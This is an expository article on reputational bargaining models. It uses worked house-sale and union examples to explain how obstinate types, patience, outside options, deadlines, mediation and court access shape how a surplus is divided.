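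In this case, the absolute size of the reputations does matter, because patience is a bigger advantage when obstinate types are rarer. If both reputations are 0.0001 instead of 0.01, the race lasts twice as long, which gives the buyer more time to pull ahead. The probability that the owner concedes at the start then rises from 0.9 to 0.99.

### Why a small compromise amounts to giving in

So far the parties could only hold out or concede, but real negotiators can also make new offers. Abreu and Gul's most surprising result is that this freedom hardly matters when the parties can make offers often, even though it seems obvious that two rational parties would use it to meet in the middle.

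Suppose the buyer raises the offer from $17,000 to $17,400. An obstinate buyer would never do this, so the owner now knows that the buyer is rational, while the buyer still doesn't know whether the owner is. This is Myerson's one-sided case with the roles reversed, and the owner can get nearly the whole 0.6 by continuing to insist on it.

Counting rounds shows how quickly this happens. From now on, the buyer will refuse to pay $18,000 only if there is at least a 0.4 chance that the owner will settle for less in the current round. Each time the owner doesn't settle, the owner's reputation rises by a factor of 5/3. Starting from 0.01, it reaches 1 after about nine refusals, or nine weeks with weekly offers, compared with a possible 46 years if neither side had shown any flexibility. A rational owner can easily hold out for nine weeks, and so turns down the $17,400. The buyer can expect at most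 about 0.41 of the surplus, hardly more than the 0.40 from paying $18,000 immediately.

The same is true of an offer to split the difference at $17,500. Both parties might prefer that price to a long fight, but whoever proposes it first reveals that they are rational and ends up accepting the other side's demand, so even two rational parties can't easily avoid the contest. With frequent offers, the only decision that matters is when to concede, as assumed in the simpler game.

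The argument doesn't depend on whose turn it is to make an offer. Abreu and Gul allow any schedule of offers, whether alternating, simultaneous or irregular, as long as each side can make at least one offer within any short interval. As that interval shrinks towards zero, the probabilities of different prices and dates of agreement approach those in the concession game. Their proof shows that once a party reveals itself to be rational, by whatever offer, both sides end up with almost exactly what they would have got if it had conceded.

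In Rubinstein's theory, if one party makes 100 offers for each one from an equally patient opponent, its share of the surplus approaches 100/101 as offers become more frequent. In the reputational model, the extra offers give that party no advantage in the same limit, because proposing a compromise would reveal that it is rational.

The assumption about obstinate types also avoids a problem in earlier models, where each side was unsure how much the other valued the good. Fanning and Wolitzky explain that every offer in those models is a signal, and the parties may read an unexpected offer as weakness. Different readings support very different equilibria. In Abreu and Gul's model, only a rational party can make an unexpected offer. A party that keeps repeating an obstinate type's demand can't look weak, since an obstinate type would do the same.

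This independence from procedure has limits. If each side can choose among several demands, the outcome can depend on who announces one first. Abreu and Gul don't consider this order a mere procedural detail, and see no reason to expect it to be irrelevant.

Abreu and Gul's result can also fail if some obstinate types are less rigid than they appear. Suppose an obstinate buyer asks for 0.6, a price of $17,000, but would secretly accept 0.48, a price of $17,600. An owner who wants to give up would then offer $17,600 instead of conceding fully. An obstinate buyer would accept, but a rational one would refuse, and each side would then know that the other was rational. From there they would bargain as in Rubinstein's model, where equally patient parties who take turns each get 0.5, which the buyer prefers to 0.48. But the 0.5 depends on who can make offers and how often, so the procedure matters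 again. Abreu and Gul suggest that their result might still hold if there were enough other kinds of obstinate type, but they don't prove it.

The model also predicts that a party will stick to its opening demand until it suddenly accepts the other side's, rather than moving towards it in small steps. Wolitzky calls this prediction contrary to fact, since studies of union contracts find more compromise settlements than war-of-attrition models allow. Fanning and Wolitzky note that models with a richer variety of obstinate types, including some that change their demands over time, can avoid this prediction.

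## Does a more extreme demand win a larger share?

So far, the buyer and the owner have each insisted on 0.6 of the surplus. Suppose the buyer now holds out for 0.7, which means a price of $16,500, while the owner still wants $18,000. Both discount at 5% a year, and each has a 1-in-100 chance of being obstinate. The buyer would get more than before if the owner gave in, but overall the higher demand doesn't help the buyer, and it does help the owner.

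As before, each side concedes just fast enough to keep the other waiting. An owner who turns down $16,500 for a year loses 5% of 0.3, or 0.015, and would gain 0.3 if the buyer conceded, so the buyer needs to concede with a 5% chance each year. A buyer who turns down $18,000 loses 5% of 0.4, or 0.02, and would also gain 0.3 if the owner conceded, so the owner needs to concede with a 6.7% chance. Because the owner concedes faster, the owner's reputation grows faster. It would reach 1 after 69 years, and the buyer's after 92. For both to reach 1 at the same time, the buyer has to concede at the very start with probability 0.68. A rational buyer still expects 0.40, as with a demand of 0.6, while a rational owner's expected share rises from 0.40 to about 0.505.

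A low offer works against the buyer because the owner loses little by refusing it. The owner is willing to wait even for a small chance that the buyer will soon give in. Rational buyers therefore give in slowly, so a buyer who hasn't given in yet has given little evidence of being obstinate.

The table shows what happens when the buyer makes other demands and the owner sticks to 0.6. The last two columns repeat the calculation with a one-in-a-million chance that each side is obstinate.

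| Buyer's demand | Price | Initial concession | Buyer expects | Owner expects | Buyer expects (one in a million) | Owner expects (one in a million) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.45 | $17,750 | Owner, 0.72 | 0.44 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| 0.50 | $17,500 | Owner, 0.60 | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| 0.55 | $17,250 | Owner, 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.45 | 0.52 | 0.45 |
| 0.60 | $17,000 | None | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
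| 0.70 | $16,500 | Buyer, 0.68 | 0.40 | 0.505 | 0.40 | 0.59 |
| 0.80 | $16,000 | Buyer, 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.56 | 0.40 | 0.60 |

The buyer does best by asking for slightly more than half. In *Bargaining, Reputation, and Equilibrium Selection in Repeated Games with Contracts*, Abreu and Pearce (2007) call it naive to expect a bargainer to imitate the greediest type available, because a more moderate demand can yield more in the war of attrition.

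The greedy demand does poorly even when the buyer's obstinacy is real. A buyer who truly will not pay more than $16,500, facing an owner who demands 0.6, eventually gets that price about 99 times in 100. But half the time it takes more than ten years, so the prospect is worth only 0.40 today.

### Why greed costs more when obstinacy is rare

If obstinate types are one in a million instead of one in 100, the buyer who demands 0.7 has to concede at the start with probability 0.97 instead of 0.68. Reputations then have longer to grow, which widens the lead of the side whose reputation grows faster, as it does when that side's advantage comes from patience. If neither side conceded at the start, the owner's reputation would outgrow the buyer's by a factor of about 32, compared with 3 in the one-in-100 case.

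The greedy buyer can lose the race even if it is more likely than the owner to be obstinate, provided both probabilities are small enough. Suppose the buyer is ten times as likely to be obstinate. If the probabilities are 1 in 100 for the buyer and 1 in 1,000 for the owner, the buyer wins the race and expects 0.56. At 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000, the two sides tie. At 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a million, the buyer loses and has to concede at the start with probability 0.68.

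Fanning and Wolitzky put all this into one condition. Party i wins the race when

(ln z_i / ln z_j) × (r_i / r_j) × (1 − a_j)/(1 − a_i) < 1

A party is therefore stronger if it has a better reputation, more patience or a smaller demand. Reputations affect strength only through their logarithms. As both parties' probabilities of being obstinate shrink with their ratio fixed, the ratio of the logarithms approaches 1, so a better reputation gives less and less advantage. In the limit, demands and patience determine which party is weaker, and the probability that this party concedes immediately approaches 1.

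### Choosing whom to imitate

A real buyer can choose from many demands, and for each one there might be an obstinate person who insists on it. Abreu and Gul therefore give each side a set of obstinate types. One party announces a demand, and the other accepts it or announces its own. If the two demands add up to more than 1, a war of attrition follows.

A rational party now has to consider how many others will copy the same type. Suppose 50 of 10,000 buyers obstinately demand 0.5 and another 50 obstinately demand 0.7. They face owners who demand 0.6 and have a reputation of 1 in 100. If all 9,900 rational buyers asked for 0.5, anyone asking for 0.7 would have to be obstinate, and a rational owner would give in at once. Some rational buyers would then switch to 0.7, which would make that demand weaker evidence of obstinacy.

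Rational buyers stop switching when both demands have the same expected payoff. In this example, that happens when about 8,520 of them ask for 0.5 and 1,380 ask for 0.7. Of the 1,430 buyers who ask for 0.7, 50 are obstinate, or 3.5%, compared with 0.6% of those who ask for 0.5. The owner gives in at once to a demand for 0.7 with probability 0.13 and to a demand for 0.5 with probability 0.39, and a rational buyer expects about 0.44 either way.

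Greedy demands don't disappear, but few rational parties can make them profitably. If one in a million buyers and owners were obstinate, about 1.2% of rational buyers would ask for 0.7, compared with 14% here. A type becomes less worth imitating as more people imitate it, which lets Abreu and Gul prove that all equilibria of this larger game lead to the same distribution of outcomes.

### Back to the Rubinstein split

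When obstinate types are very rare and both parties are equally patient, the side with the smaller demand almost certainly wins. If the owner wants 0.6, the buyer should therefore ask for just under 0.6. But then the owner should ask for slightly less than the buyer. They can keep undercutting each other until both ask for half and their demands no longer conflict.

If one party is more patient, the undercutting stops at a different split. Suppose the buyer discounts at 5% a year and the owner at 10%. If the buyer demands 2/3, the owner is offered 1/3 and loses 10% of that, or about 0.033, for each year of refusing. If the owner demands more than 1/3, the buyer is offered less than 2/3 and loses less than 5% of 2/3, which is also about 0.033, for each year of refusing. The buyer therefore wins the race against any such demand and can count on very nearly 2/3. By the same argument, the owner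 can count on very nearly 1/3 by demanding 1/3. These shares add up to almost the whole surplus, so neither side can get much more and there is almost no delay.

This is the Rubinstein split, and the parties' shares approach it as the probability of obstinate types shrinks towards zero.

The result requires an obstinate type on each side that demands that side's Rubinstein share, or something very close to it. Abreu and Gul call a set of types rich if it contains demands close to every possible share. If every possible share has a demand within 0.01 of it, each party gets at least its Rubinstein share minus 0.02 once obstinacy is rare enough, and delay wastes at most 0.04. According to *Reputational Bargaining and Inefficient Technology Adoption* (2022), the types who demand the Rubinstein shares are enough alone. It doesn't matter which other types exist, or how common each type is relative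 to the others, provided those proportions stay fixed as obstinacy becomes rarer.

Without such types, a moderately greedy party can win a larger share than its patience would justify. If the only obstinate owners demand 0.6 and the only obstinate buyers demand 0.7, equally patient parties end up with 0.6 for the owner and 0.4 for the buyer. The owner gets its full demand because it is less greedy than the buyer. If obstinate buyers also demand exactly 0.6, the parties tie and waste 0.2 of the surplus, however rare obstinacy is. Abreu and Gul prove that such waste occurs only when there is an exact tie.

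The other essential assumption is that the two probabilities shrink at the same rate, meaning that neither side ever becomes more than some fixed number of times as likely as the other to be obstinate. If the owner's probability shrinks to zero while the buyer's stays at 1 in 1,000, we reach Myerson's case, in which the owner is known to be rational and the buyer gets whatever the greediest obstinate buyer demands. A more extreme demand also wins a larger share for a party that is vastly more patient than its opponent, if the probabilities of obstinacy stay fixed.

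### Kambe's model of becoming bound

Abreu and Gul credit Shinsuke Kambe, who was building on an early draft of their paper, with discovering the fact behind their limit result. Kambe's *Bargaining with Imperfect Commitment* (1994) also removed the need to assume a list of obstinate types. In the model, both parties start out rational and announce demands simultaneously. If the demands add up to no more than 1, each party gets its demand and half of anything left over. Otherwise, party i becomes bound to its demand with probability z_i, without the other party knowing, and a war of attrition begins.

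Fanning and Wolitzky report that in equilibrium the demands add up to exactly 1 and would lead to a tie in the reputational race. The tie condition is

r_i·ln z_i·(1 − a_j) = r_j·ln z_j·(1 − a_i)

Since the demands add up to 1, 1 − a_j is simply a_i. Substituting this gives r_i·ln z_i·a_i = r_j·ln z_j·(1 − a_i), and so

a_i = r_j·ln z_j / (r_i·ln z_i + r_j·ln z_j)

(Fanning and Wolitzky's survey has ln z_i in the numerator, which must be a misprint, since the two shares would not generally add up to 1.)

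With equal patience, a party that becomes bound to its demand with probability 0.1 gets 2/3 of the surplus against one that becomes bound with probability 0.01. If the stronger party asks for 3/4 instead, it loses the race, and if it has not become bound, it gets the same 2/3 that the other side was already leaving it. But it may become bound to 3/4, and then it can only wait for the other side to concede. Even half is too much for the weaker party to ask, because it would then lose the race, have to concede at the start with probability 0.68, and expect only 1/3.

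| Party 1 becomes bound with probability | Party 2 becomes bound with probability | Party 1's share if equally patient |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.87 |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.67 |
| 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.60 |
| 0.00001 | 0.000001 | 0.55 |
| 0.001 | 0.000001 | 0.67 |

A tenfold advantage in the probability of being obstinate adds less to a party's share as both probabilities fall, and in the limit the parties get the Rubinstein split. To keep 2/3 against an opponent whose probability is one in a million, party 1 needs a probability of one in a thousand. If party 2's probability always equals the square of party 1's, party 1's share stays at 2/3 however rare obstinacy becomes. The Rubinstein limit therefore depends on the assumption that both probabilities fall at the same rate.

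In Kambe's model, a better reputation lets a party demand more, and there is no delay even when the probabilities of being stubborn are large. When demands are fixed, as in the house example, a better reputation instead makes the other party concede sooner. The abstract of the published version, *Bargaining with imperfect commitment* (1999), states the same general conclusion, that power comes from patience and from being likely to be stubborn.

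Pei asks why a party wouldn't know, when choosing its demand, whether the demand would bind it. A politician might make a public demand and only later find out whether supporters will tolerate a retreat. But Sanktjohanser (2025), in *Optimally Stubborn*, argues that leaders usually know more than their opponents about how much a retreat would hurt them at home. Her example is Theresa May, who set out "red lines" for the Brexit negotiations.

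### When obstinate parties choose their own demands

In Sanktjohanser's model, each party first learns whether it is obstinate and then chooses a demand, which an obstinate party can never lower. An obstinate party has more reason than a rational one to avoid asking for too much, because two obstinate parties with incompatible demands will never agree.

In one of her equilibria, half of all parties are obstinate and demand 1/3, while the rational ones demand 4/5. Demanding 4/5 reveals that a party is rational, so it concedes at once to a party that demands 1/3. Two parties that both demand 1/3 split the surplus equally. The parties hold out against each other only when both are rational. On average, a rational party gets 0.433 of the surplus and an obstinate one gets 0.417.

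If obstinacy is rare, the outcome can be much worse. Sanktjohanser proves that equally placed parties can then have any average payoff between 0 and 1/2. For example, nearly everyone might demand 0.9 but get only 0.1 on average. Nobody gains by demanding half instead, because the other side would assume it was facing a rational party and refuse to concede. If the two parties can behave differently from each other, any division of the surplus is also possible.

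The pressure towards moderate demands depends on how people interpret an unexpected demand. In Abreu and Gul's model, a few people always insist on half, and anyone can imitate them. Sanktjohanser shows that adding such people to her model restores the equal split in the limit, at least in equilibria where obstinate and rational parties make the same demands. Away from the limit, many outcomes can still occur even with these people in the model.

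### Bargaining with threats

While the buyer and owner argue about the house, neither gets anything. In many negotiations, though, what the parties do before they agree also affects how well off they are. For example, two countries negotiating a trade treaty can keep tariffs low while they talk, or raise them to put pressure on each other. Abreu and Pearce study this kind of bargaining between equally patient parties.

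They compare the outcome with a rule that John Nash published in 1953. If an agreement is worth 1 in total and the parties can divide it in any way, Nash's rule gives each side what it would get without an agreement, plus half of the total gain from agreeing. In the version with threats, each side first chooses what it will do if there is no agreement, knowing how this choice will affect the split.

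Suppose that the treaty is worth 1 a year and that each country gets 0.3 a year without it. Each would then get half. If country A threatens tariffs that would cost A 0.05 a year and country B 0.15, the disagreement point becomes 0.25 for A and 0.15 for B. An agreement now adds 0.6, which they split equally, so A gets 0.55 and B gets 0.45. A threat raises a country's share only if carrying it out would hurt the other country more, so B does better not to use tariffs of its own that would cost B 0.10 and A only 0.06.

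Without obstinate types, Abreu and Pearce's game has many possible outcomes. They prove that a small chance of obstinacy on each side leads to Nash's division, provided that the chances shrink at comparable rates and that each side has an obstinate type who demands its Nash share and carries out its Nash threat.

The race works as before, except that by waiting, a party now loses only the difference between the offer and what it gets in the meantime. When A demands 0.55 and B demands 0.45, each side loses 0.30 times the discount rate by refusing the other's offer. If B demands 0.50 instead, A is offered only 0.50, so A loses only 0.25 times the discount rate by refusing, while B still loses 0.30 times the rate. A's reputation then grows faster than B's, and B has to concede.

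Abreu and Pearce also allow much more complicated kinds of obstinacy, such as asking for more every month, withdrawing an offer after a deadline, or punishing the other side for improving its offer. In the limit, none of these tactics does better than demanding the same Nash share throughout and carrying out the same threat.

Suppose B's posture includes cutting its offer on a certain date. A would accept before the cut unless B might give in on that date, so B has to concede with some probability then. If the offer later goes back up, A waits for the rise and has to concede with some probability when it comes. Each party looks more obstinate if it holds out when it might have conceded, but Abreu and Pearce show that the rise helps A more than the cut helped B. B can't repeat the cut without first raising the offer again, so A comes out ahead over a long contest.

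### When toughness may not last

For this result, Abreu and Pearce assume that every obstinate party truthfully announces at the start how it will behave. Wolitzky (2011), in *Indeterminacy of Reputation Effects in Repeated Games with Contracts*, drops that assumption. A party that looks tough might then be a soft type, which makes the same demand and threats but eventually gives in.

Wolitzky's main example is a symmetric game in which Nash's rule gives each side half the surplus. If the only obstinate type is a tough one that demands half forever, every rational party gets half. If instead only one in ten obstinate parties is tough and the other nine are soft, the opponent of an obstinate-looking party can ask for everything and wait. At a 5% discount rate, waiting is worthwhile as long as the other side has a 5% chance of giving in each year, because the opponent is delaying half the surplus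 in the hope of getting all of it. Soft types can keep giving in at that rate for 46 years. After that, the opponent is sure of facing a tough type and accepts half.

Half the surplus in 46 years is worth 0.05 today, so a rational party gains very little by imitating a tough type. In Wolitzky's model it can also prove at the start that it is rational, and it will do so if that brings more than 0.05, so two rational parties can settle on any division from 5/95 to 95/5. If only one in a hundred obstinate parties were tough, the range would run from 0.5/99.5 to 99.5/0.5. Making both parties more patient doesn't narrow the range, because the imitator then has to hold out for correspondingly longer.

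Wolitzky proves something similar for a large class of games. Starting from any set of obstinate types, replacing enough of them with soft types can make almost every efficient division an equilibrium, without making obstinacy more common overall. A few soft types are not enough, so the dispute with Abreu and Pearce depends on how many people who look tough eventually give in. Fanning and Wolitzky point out that the problem doesn't arise if each obstinate type never changes its behavior, as in Abreu and Gul's model, because its first demand then reveals everything it will do.

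In these models, a party benefits from stubbornness when it persistently holds to a moderate demand, which the other side would lose a lot by refusing. Imitating a fanatic who wants nearly everything helps mainly against an opponent who is known to be flexible or is far less patient. If most people who sound like fanatics eventually back down, a rational party may do better to admit at the start that it is willing to compromise.

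## Which circumstances weaken or reverse the gain?

In the house sale so far, a party who is tired of waiting can only accept the other side's price. Most buyers could also look at another house, so a seller's reputation for obstinacy may drive them away instead of making them give in.

### Leaving instead of conceding

Suppose the buyer and the owner still demand 0.6 each, so that each offers the other 0.4, but either can leave at any time and get 0.45 elsewhere. Two equally patient parties who knew each other to be rational would each get 0.5. In this situation, as Compte and Jehiel (2002) show in *On the Role of Outside Options in Bargaining with Obstinate Parties*, rational parties stop imitating obstinate types. Fanning and Wolitzky write the condition as

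a_i > v_i > w_i > 1 − a_j

where a_i is party i's demand, as before, v_i is what it would get in Rubinstein's game, and w_i is its outside option. In the example, the four numbers are 0.6, 0.5, 0.45 and 0.4.

Without an outside option, the owner would eventually accept 0.4, but this owner would rather leave. If a buyer who is only pretending to be obstinate convinces the owner, the owner leaves and the buyer gets 0.45 instead of the 0.5 it could have had by dropping the pretence. All rational parties therefore drop it at the first opportunity. Anyone who still insists must be obstinate, and the other side leaves at once. If each side has a 1-in-100 chance of being obstinate, a rational party expects 0.4995 with outside options and 0.40 without them, even though two rational parties never use those options.

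Compte and Jehiel reach a similar conclusion when outside options become available only later, or when only one party has one. *The power of outside options in the presence of obstinate types* (2022) reports that outside options also reduce imitation in the laboratory.

The result weakens when some obstinate types are moderate. A buyer who insists on 0.52 leaves the owner 0.48, which is more than the 0.45 the owner would get by leaving. The owner therefore has no reason to leave, and a rational buyer can still gain by imitating this type. If there is a type for every possible demand, rational parties choose moderate demands. As obstinacy becomes rare, those demands add up to 1, so 1 − a_j equals a_i and the condition can't hold. Fanning and Wolitzky conclude that Compte and Jehiel's objection matters most when obstinate types are few and fairly aggressive. Even with moderate types, an outside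 option limits what obstinacy can win, because the owner will never settle for less than 0.45.

In Ozyurt's *'Take it or Leave it' Offers* (2015), some obstinate types will walk out unless the other side accepts their demand, and a rational party can imitate them. When one party can make this threat, only one deal is possible, no surplus is lost, and bargaining power shifts to the party who can set the deadline.

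### When the alternative is another negotiation

People who walk away often then bargain with someone else who might be just as obstinate. Atakan and Ekmekci (2014), in *Bargaining and Reputation in Search Markets*, model a market in which firms and workers arrive, meet at random, and bargain over a surplus of 1. Anyone who leaves a match returns to the market to wait for another. If firms and workers arrive at the same rate and new matches take almost no time to find, neither side makes an initial concession. Together they get 2 − a₁ − a₂, where a₁ and a₂ are the shares that the obstinate types on each side demand. If both demand 0.6, the total is 0.8.

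Suppose workers conceded at the start half the time. A firm would then expect 0.5 from each new match, so if its worker didn't concede, it would rather try another worker than accept 0.4. No firm would ever concede. But the war of attrition requires both sides to be willing to concede, so this can't be an equilibrium.

In Abreu and Gul's model, this waste persists as the chance of obstinacy approaches zero only if the parties tie exactly, whereas in the market it is the normal result of balanced entry. In an earlier version (2010), Atakan and Ekmekci also find that the loss depends on what the obstinate types demand, not on how common they are. Compte and Jehiel's outside option prevents the fight because it is worth 0.45 whatever happens. In the market, the alternative is another fight of the same kind, worth only 0.4.

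If many more workers arrive than firms, or many more firms than workers, only one side's reputation matters, as in Myerson's theorem, and obstinate types determine the terms. Fanning and Wolitzky note that each side in this market has only one obstinate type, and that more moderate types might reduce the waste.

### Bargaining against a deadline

Suppose the buyer's mortgage offer will expire at an unknown moment in the thirteenth week from now, after which no sale is possible. *Reputational Bargaining and Deadlines* (Fanning, 2016) studies uncertain deadlines like this one.

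For the first twelve weeks, waiting costs each party only its 5% discount rate, so each concedes at 10% a year as before. In the last week, waiting may cost them the whole deal. Write h for the rate at which the deadline arrives, given that it hasn't yet. The owner must then concede at the rate

L₂ = (r₁ + h)(1 − a₂)/(a₁ + a₂ − 1)

to keep the buyer indifferent. When one day is left, h is 365 a year, and both parties concede about 7,300 times as fast as in the first week.

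If there were 10,000 such negotiations, with the buyer's reputation at 0.02 and the owner's at 0.01, the owner would concede at the start in 5,000 of them. Only about 225 more would reach agreement in the next twelve weeks, and about 3,800 would reach it in the final week. About 950 would lose the deal because the offer expired first. Brown University's profile *Jack Fanning* quotes Fanning as saying that nearly all agreements come at the start or right at the deadline, and compares such standoffs with the talks over the US debt ceiling.

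A deadline can also cancel the advantage of patience. If the buyer discounts at 5% and the owner at 10%, patience alone would give the buyer 2/3. But when one day is left, the risk of losing the deal is much larger than either discount rate, so the two parties are almost equally impatient. The rarer obstinate types are, the more of the reputational race takes place in the final hours, when the party that demands less wins. If the parties can imitate obstinate types with fixed demands of every size, each ends up with half. In general, Fanning finds that the shares approach those given by Nash's rule, however impatient either party is.

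Whether obstinate types can change their demands over time matters here, though it did not in Abreu and Pearce's model. The best type to imitate demands, at each moment, what alternating offers would give at that moment, and the shares then approach those of an alternating-offers game with the same deadline. Patience again affects the shares, but only slightly when the deadline is near. The buyer's share is about 0.503 with the three-month deadline and would be about 0.59 with a ten-year deadline.

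The same conclusions hold when everyone knows the deadline but not how long it will take to carry out a deal. In the *Supplement to "Reputational Bargaining and Deadlines"* (2016), Fanning gives the example of the last day sports teams can trade players. Two teams may agree before midnight and still lose the deal because they don't finish the paperwork in time.

### Waiting for news

Parties may also fail to agree if they expect news on a future date. Suppose two parties in a divided legislature are deadlocked, and an election will show which of them can more easily hold out. Fanning (2018), in *No compromise*, shows that rational parties may demand almost the whole surplus and then wait for the news. This can happen even as obstinate types become vanishingly rare, a case in which Abreu and Gul's model predicts almost immediate agreement.

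As a rough illustration, suppose each party demands 0.9 of the surplus, and the election is equally likely to make either one give in and take 0.1. Each then expects 0.5 from waiting, minus what they lose from the delay, so both would be better off splitting the surplus equally today.

But suppose one of them proposes an equal split and leaves the offer open. The other can wait for the election, get 0.9 if the news is good, and still take half if it is bad. Waiting is now worth 0.7 to that party before subtracting the loss from delay, so it turns the offer down. Knowing this, neither party proposes the compromise.

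### Mediators who sometimes fail

Fanning (2019), in *Mediation in reputational bargaining*, proves that one form of mediation does not solve this problem in Abreu and Gul's model, because it leaves the outcome unchanged. In this method, described by John Dunlop, a mediator and former US labor secretary, the mediator privately asks each side whether it would accept a certain deal, and announces the deal only if both say yes. The method might be expected to help because the parties could accept a compromise without revealing to each other that they are flexible.

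Suppose the mediator suggests $17,500 for the house, and a rational buyer always accepts. If the mediator announces nothing, the buyer knows that the owner refused. If rational owners also always accepted, the buyer would conclude that this owner was obstinate and pay $18,000 at once. A rational owner would then do better to refuse and collect the extra $500. Fanning also rules out any improvement when the parties accept only some of the time.

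The method works if the mediator sometimes fails to announce a deal that both sides have accepted. By Fanning's formula, the mediator in the house sale can announce 98.5% of these deals. When the buyer hears nothing, the probability that the owner is obstinate rises from 1% to about 40% instead of 100%, so the buyer keeps holding out for a while and a rational owner no longer gains by saying no. Each rational party expects 0.498 instead of 0.40.

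In Fanning's example, both sides demand 0.75 and have a 1-in-4 chance of being obstinate. The mediator can announce at most 79% of the accepted deals, which raises a rational party's payoff from 0.25 to 0.40. The highest possible payoff would be 0.44, if rational parties split equally with each other and conceded immediately to obstinate ones. Fanning suggests not paying mediators to reach early agreements, because the method depends on their occasional failures.

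Fanning (2023) derives the best possible mediation method in *Optimal Dynamic Mediation*. The mediator immediately asks both parties whether they are flexible or obstinate, then times the suggestions so that deals between two flexible parties tend to come sooner than deals involving an obstinate one. If the parties care only about their expected share, this method helps only when the probability of obstinacy is smaller than the share that obstinate parties demand. An arbitrator who can impose outcomes does better, but must sometimes impose disagreement, which may be hard to enforce.

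Mediation can have large effects in real disputes. Fanning cites a study by Emery and colleagues, who randomly assigned child custody disputes to mediation. Parents settled 89% of the mediated cases out of court, compared with 28% of the others. But mediators also calm people and acknowledge their grievances, so we can't tell from the study how much of the effect came from passing on private answers.

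### Going to court

When one side can take the dispute to court, its threat to sue can backfire. Ekmekci and Zhang's *Reputational Bargaining with External Resolution Opportunities* (2025) models the obstinate parties as those with justified claims and the rational ones as bluffing.

Suppose the buyer says that an earlier contract fixed the price of the house at $17,000. A buyer who has such a contract never gives way, and sues as soon as the chance arises, for example when a lawyer agrees to take the case. These chances arrive at a rate of 20% a year. A buyer without a contract can bluff by suing at any time. Once sued, the owner can give in or fight. If the owner fights, the court will make a bluffing buyer pay $18,000.

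Suppose suing costs the buyer $100 and fighting costs the owner $800. In equilibrium, four out of five lawsuits are bluffs. An owner who fights spends $800 for a 4/5 chance of saving $1,000, so fighting and giving in are equally good for the owner.

The owner interprets a buyer's not suing differently depending on how common real contracts are. If they are rare, bluffers can't sue often without making up more than four-fifths of all lawsuits. Buyers with contracts therefore sue more often than bluffers, and a buyer who hasn't sued is probably bluffing. If more than one buyer in five has a contract, bluffers sue more often than buyers with contracts, and not suing makes a buyer more credible.

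The buyer can therefore gain or lose from access to a court. Suppose each party has a 1% chance of being justified. Without a court, each expects a payoff of 0.40. With a court, the buyer concedes at the start with probability 0.90, and a rational owner expects 0.58. If each party's chance of being justified is 30%, the owner is the one who concedes at the start when there is a court, with probability 0.56, and a rational buyer expects 0.51.

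The gain disappears above about 90%, because an owner who is almost certain to fight isn't worth suing. If suing and fighting each cost $500, a bluffing buyer would never benefit from the court.

Ekmekci and Zhang find that, as justified claims become very rare, access to a court never helps the party that has it. If chances to sue arrive at a higher rate than that party discounts the future, it gets the share it would get if its discount rate equaled the arrival rate. Here the buyer's effective discount rate would rise from 5% to 20%, and its share would fall from 1/2 to 1/5. If both parties can often go to court, inefficient delay can persist even when justified claims are very rare.

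### Not knowing how patient the other side is

So far, each party has known how patient the other is. Suppose instead that the owner can't tell how patient the buyer is. The owner and nine out of ten buyers discount at 10% a year, and the tenth buyer discounts at 5%. If the split depended only on patience, the owner would get 1/2 against an impatient buyer and 1/3 against a patient one.

Abreu, Pearce and Stacchetti (2015), in *One-sided uncertainty and delay in reputational bargaining*, show that if obstinate types make fixed demands and are very rare, the owner gets only about 1/3 from any buyer, and agreement comes almost at once. In the war of attrition, impatient buyers concede first. If one buyer in a million is obstinate, and no buyer concedes at the very start, the impatient buyers have all conceded after about a sixth of the longest possible contest. After that, the owner faces only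 patient or obstinate buyers. The rarer obstinacy is, the more this later part determines who wins, so even impatient buyers get the same terms as patient ones.

The result changes if some obstinate buyers wait before making their first demand. A patient buyer can then show patience by imitating them, because an impatient buyer loses more by waiting. Abreu and colleagues find that, for many discount rates and probabilities, there is considerable delay and the owner does substantially better than one would expect from the 1/3 figure. The terms also depend on how common patient buyers are.

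Better information about whether a party is really committed to its demand doesn't always help the parties agree. Fanning and Wolitzky report Deepal Basak's finding that conclusive evidence leads to immediate agreement, but partial evidence can increase the waste.

### Forgetting

Reputation depends on memory, because a bargainer has to know how long the other side has held out. In *Conditional Recall*, Schlegel and Sun (2025) ask what would happen if a bargainer could take a pill to forget this while the other side watched.

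In Schlegel and Sun's example, a carpet is worth $12,000 to a buyer and $2,000 to the vendor. The buyer offers $4,000 and the vendor asks for $10,000, so each demands 0.8 of the surplus, and either might be stubborn. A buyer who has taken the pill doesn't know whether the haggling has lasted a minute or a day. The buyer's opinion of the vendor therefore can't change, and a buyer who wouldn't concede at the start never will. They describe an equilibrium in which the vendor understands this and accepts $4,000.

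This equilibrium is questionable. The buyer knows that a flexible vendor would give in immediately, so if the haggling continues, the vendor is probably stubborn and the buyer would do better to pay $10,000. The example also assumes that the vendor has no pill. If both could forget, each might wait forever for the other to give in.

Schlegel and Sun also describe a gang that extorts money from one business after another and kills any owner who offers too little. If only one owner forgets the earlier murders, that owner gains nothing, because the gang still wants to frighten the next one. If all the owners forget together and the gang knows it, a murder no longer builds a reputation, and the gang accepts low offers. No pill lets people forget like this, but Schlegel and Sun suggest that AI agents could forget credibly if they ran on secure hardware that deletes what they have learned.

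Forgetting can also cause delay. *What Slips the Mind Stalls the Deal* (2025) considers a simpler game in which one party makes all the offers before a deadline. If the other party remembers everything, it accepts the first offer. If it can't keep track of time, it may reject even the last offer because it doesn't realize the deadline has come.

### One reputation, several opponents

When a firm gives in to one union, its other unions may notice. Kuvalekar and Sanktjohanser study a central party that negotiates with two opponents at the same time, where everyone sees each concession. The central party is either obstinate in both disputes or rational in both. If it concedes to one opponent, the other learns that it is rational, and the central party must immediately concede to that opponent too.

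Suppose a firm faces two unions. Each dispute is over a surplus of 1, every party demands 0.6, and everyone discounts future gains at 5% a year. The table compares what rational parties expect to get when the two disputes are separate and when each union can see what happens in the other's dispute.

| Party | Initial reputation | Expects if disputes are separate | Expects if disputes are linked |
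| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Strong union | 0.08 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| Firm, both disputes together | 0.02 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Weak union | 0.01 | 0.40 | 0.46 |

In separate disputes, the firm has a better reputation than the weak union, which therefore concedes at the start half the time. When the disputes are linked, the firm loses this advantage.

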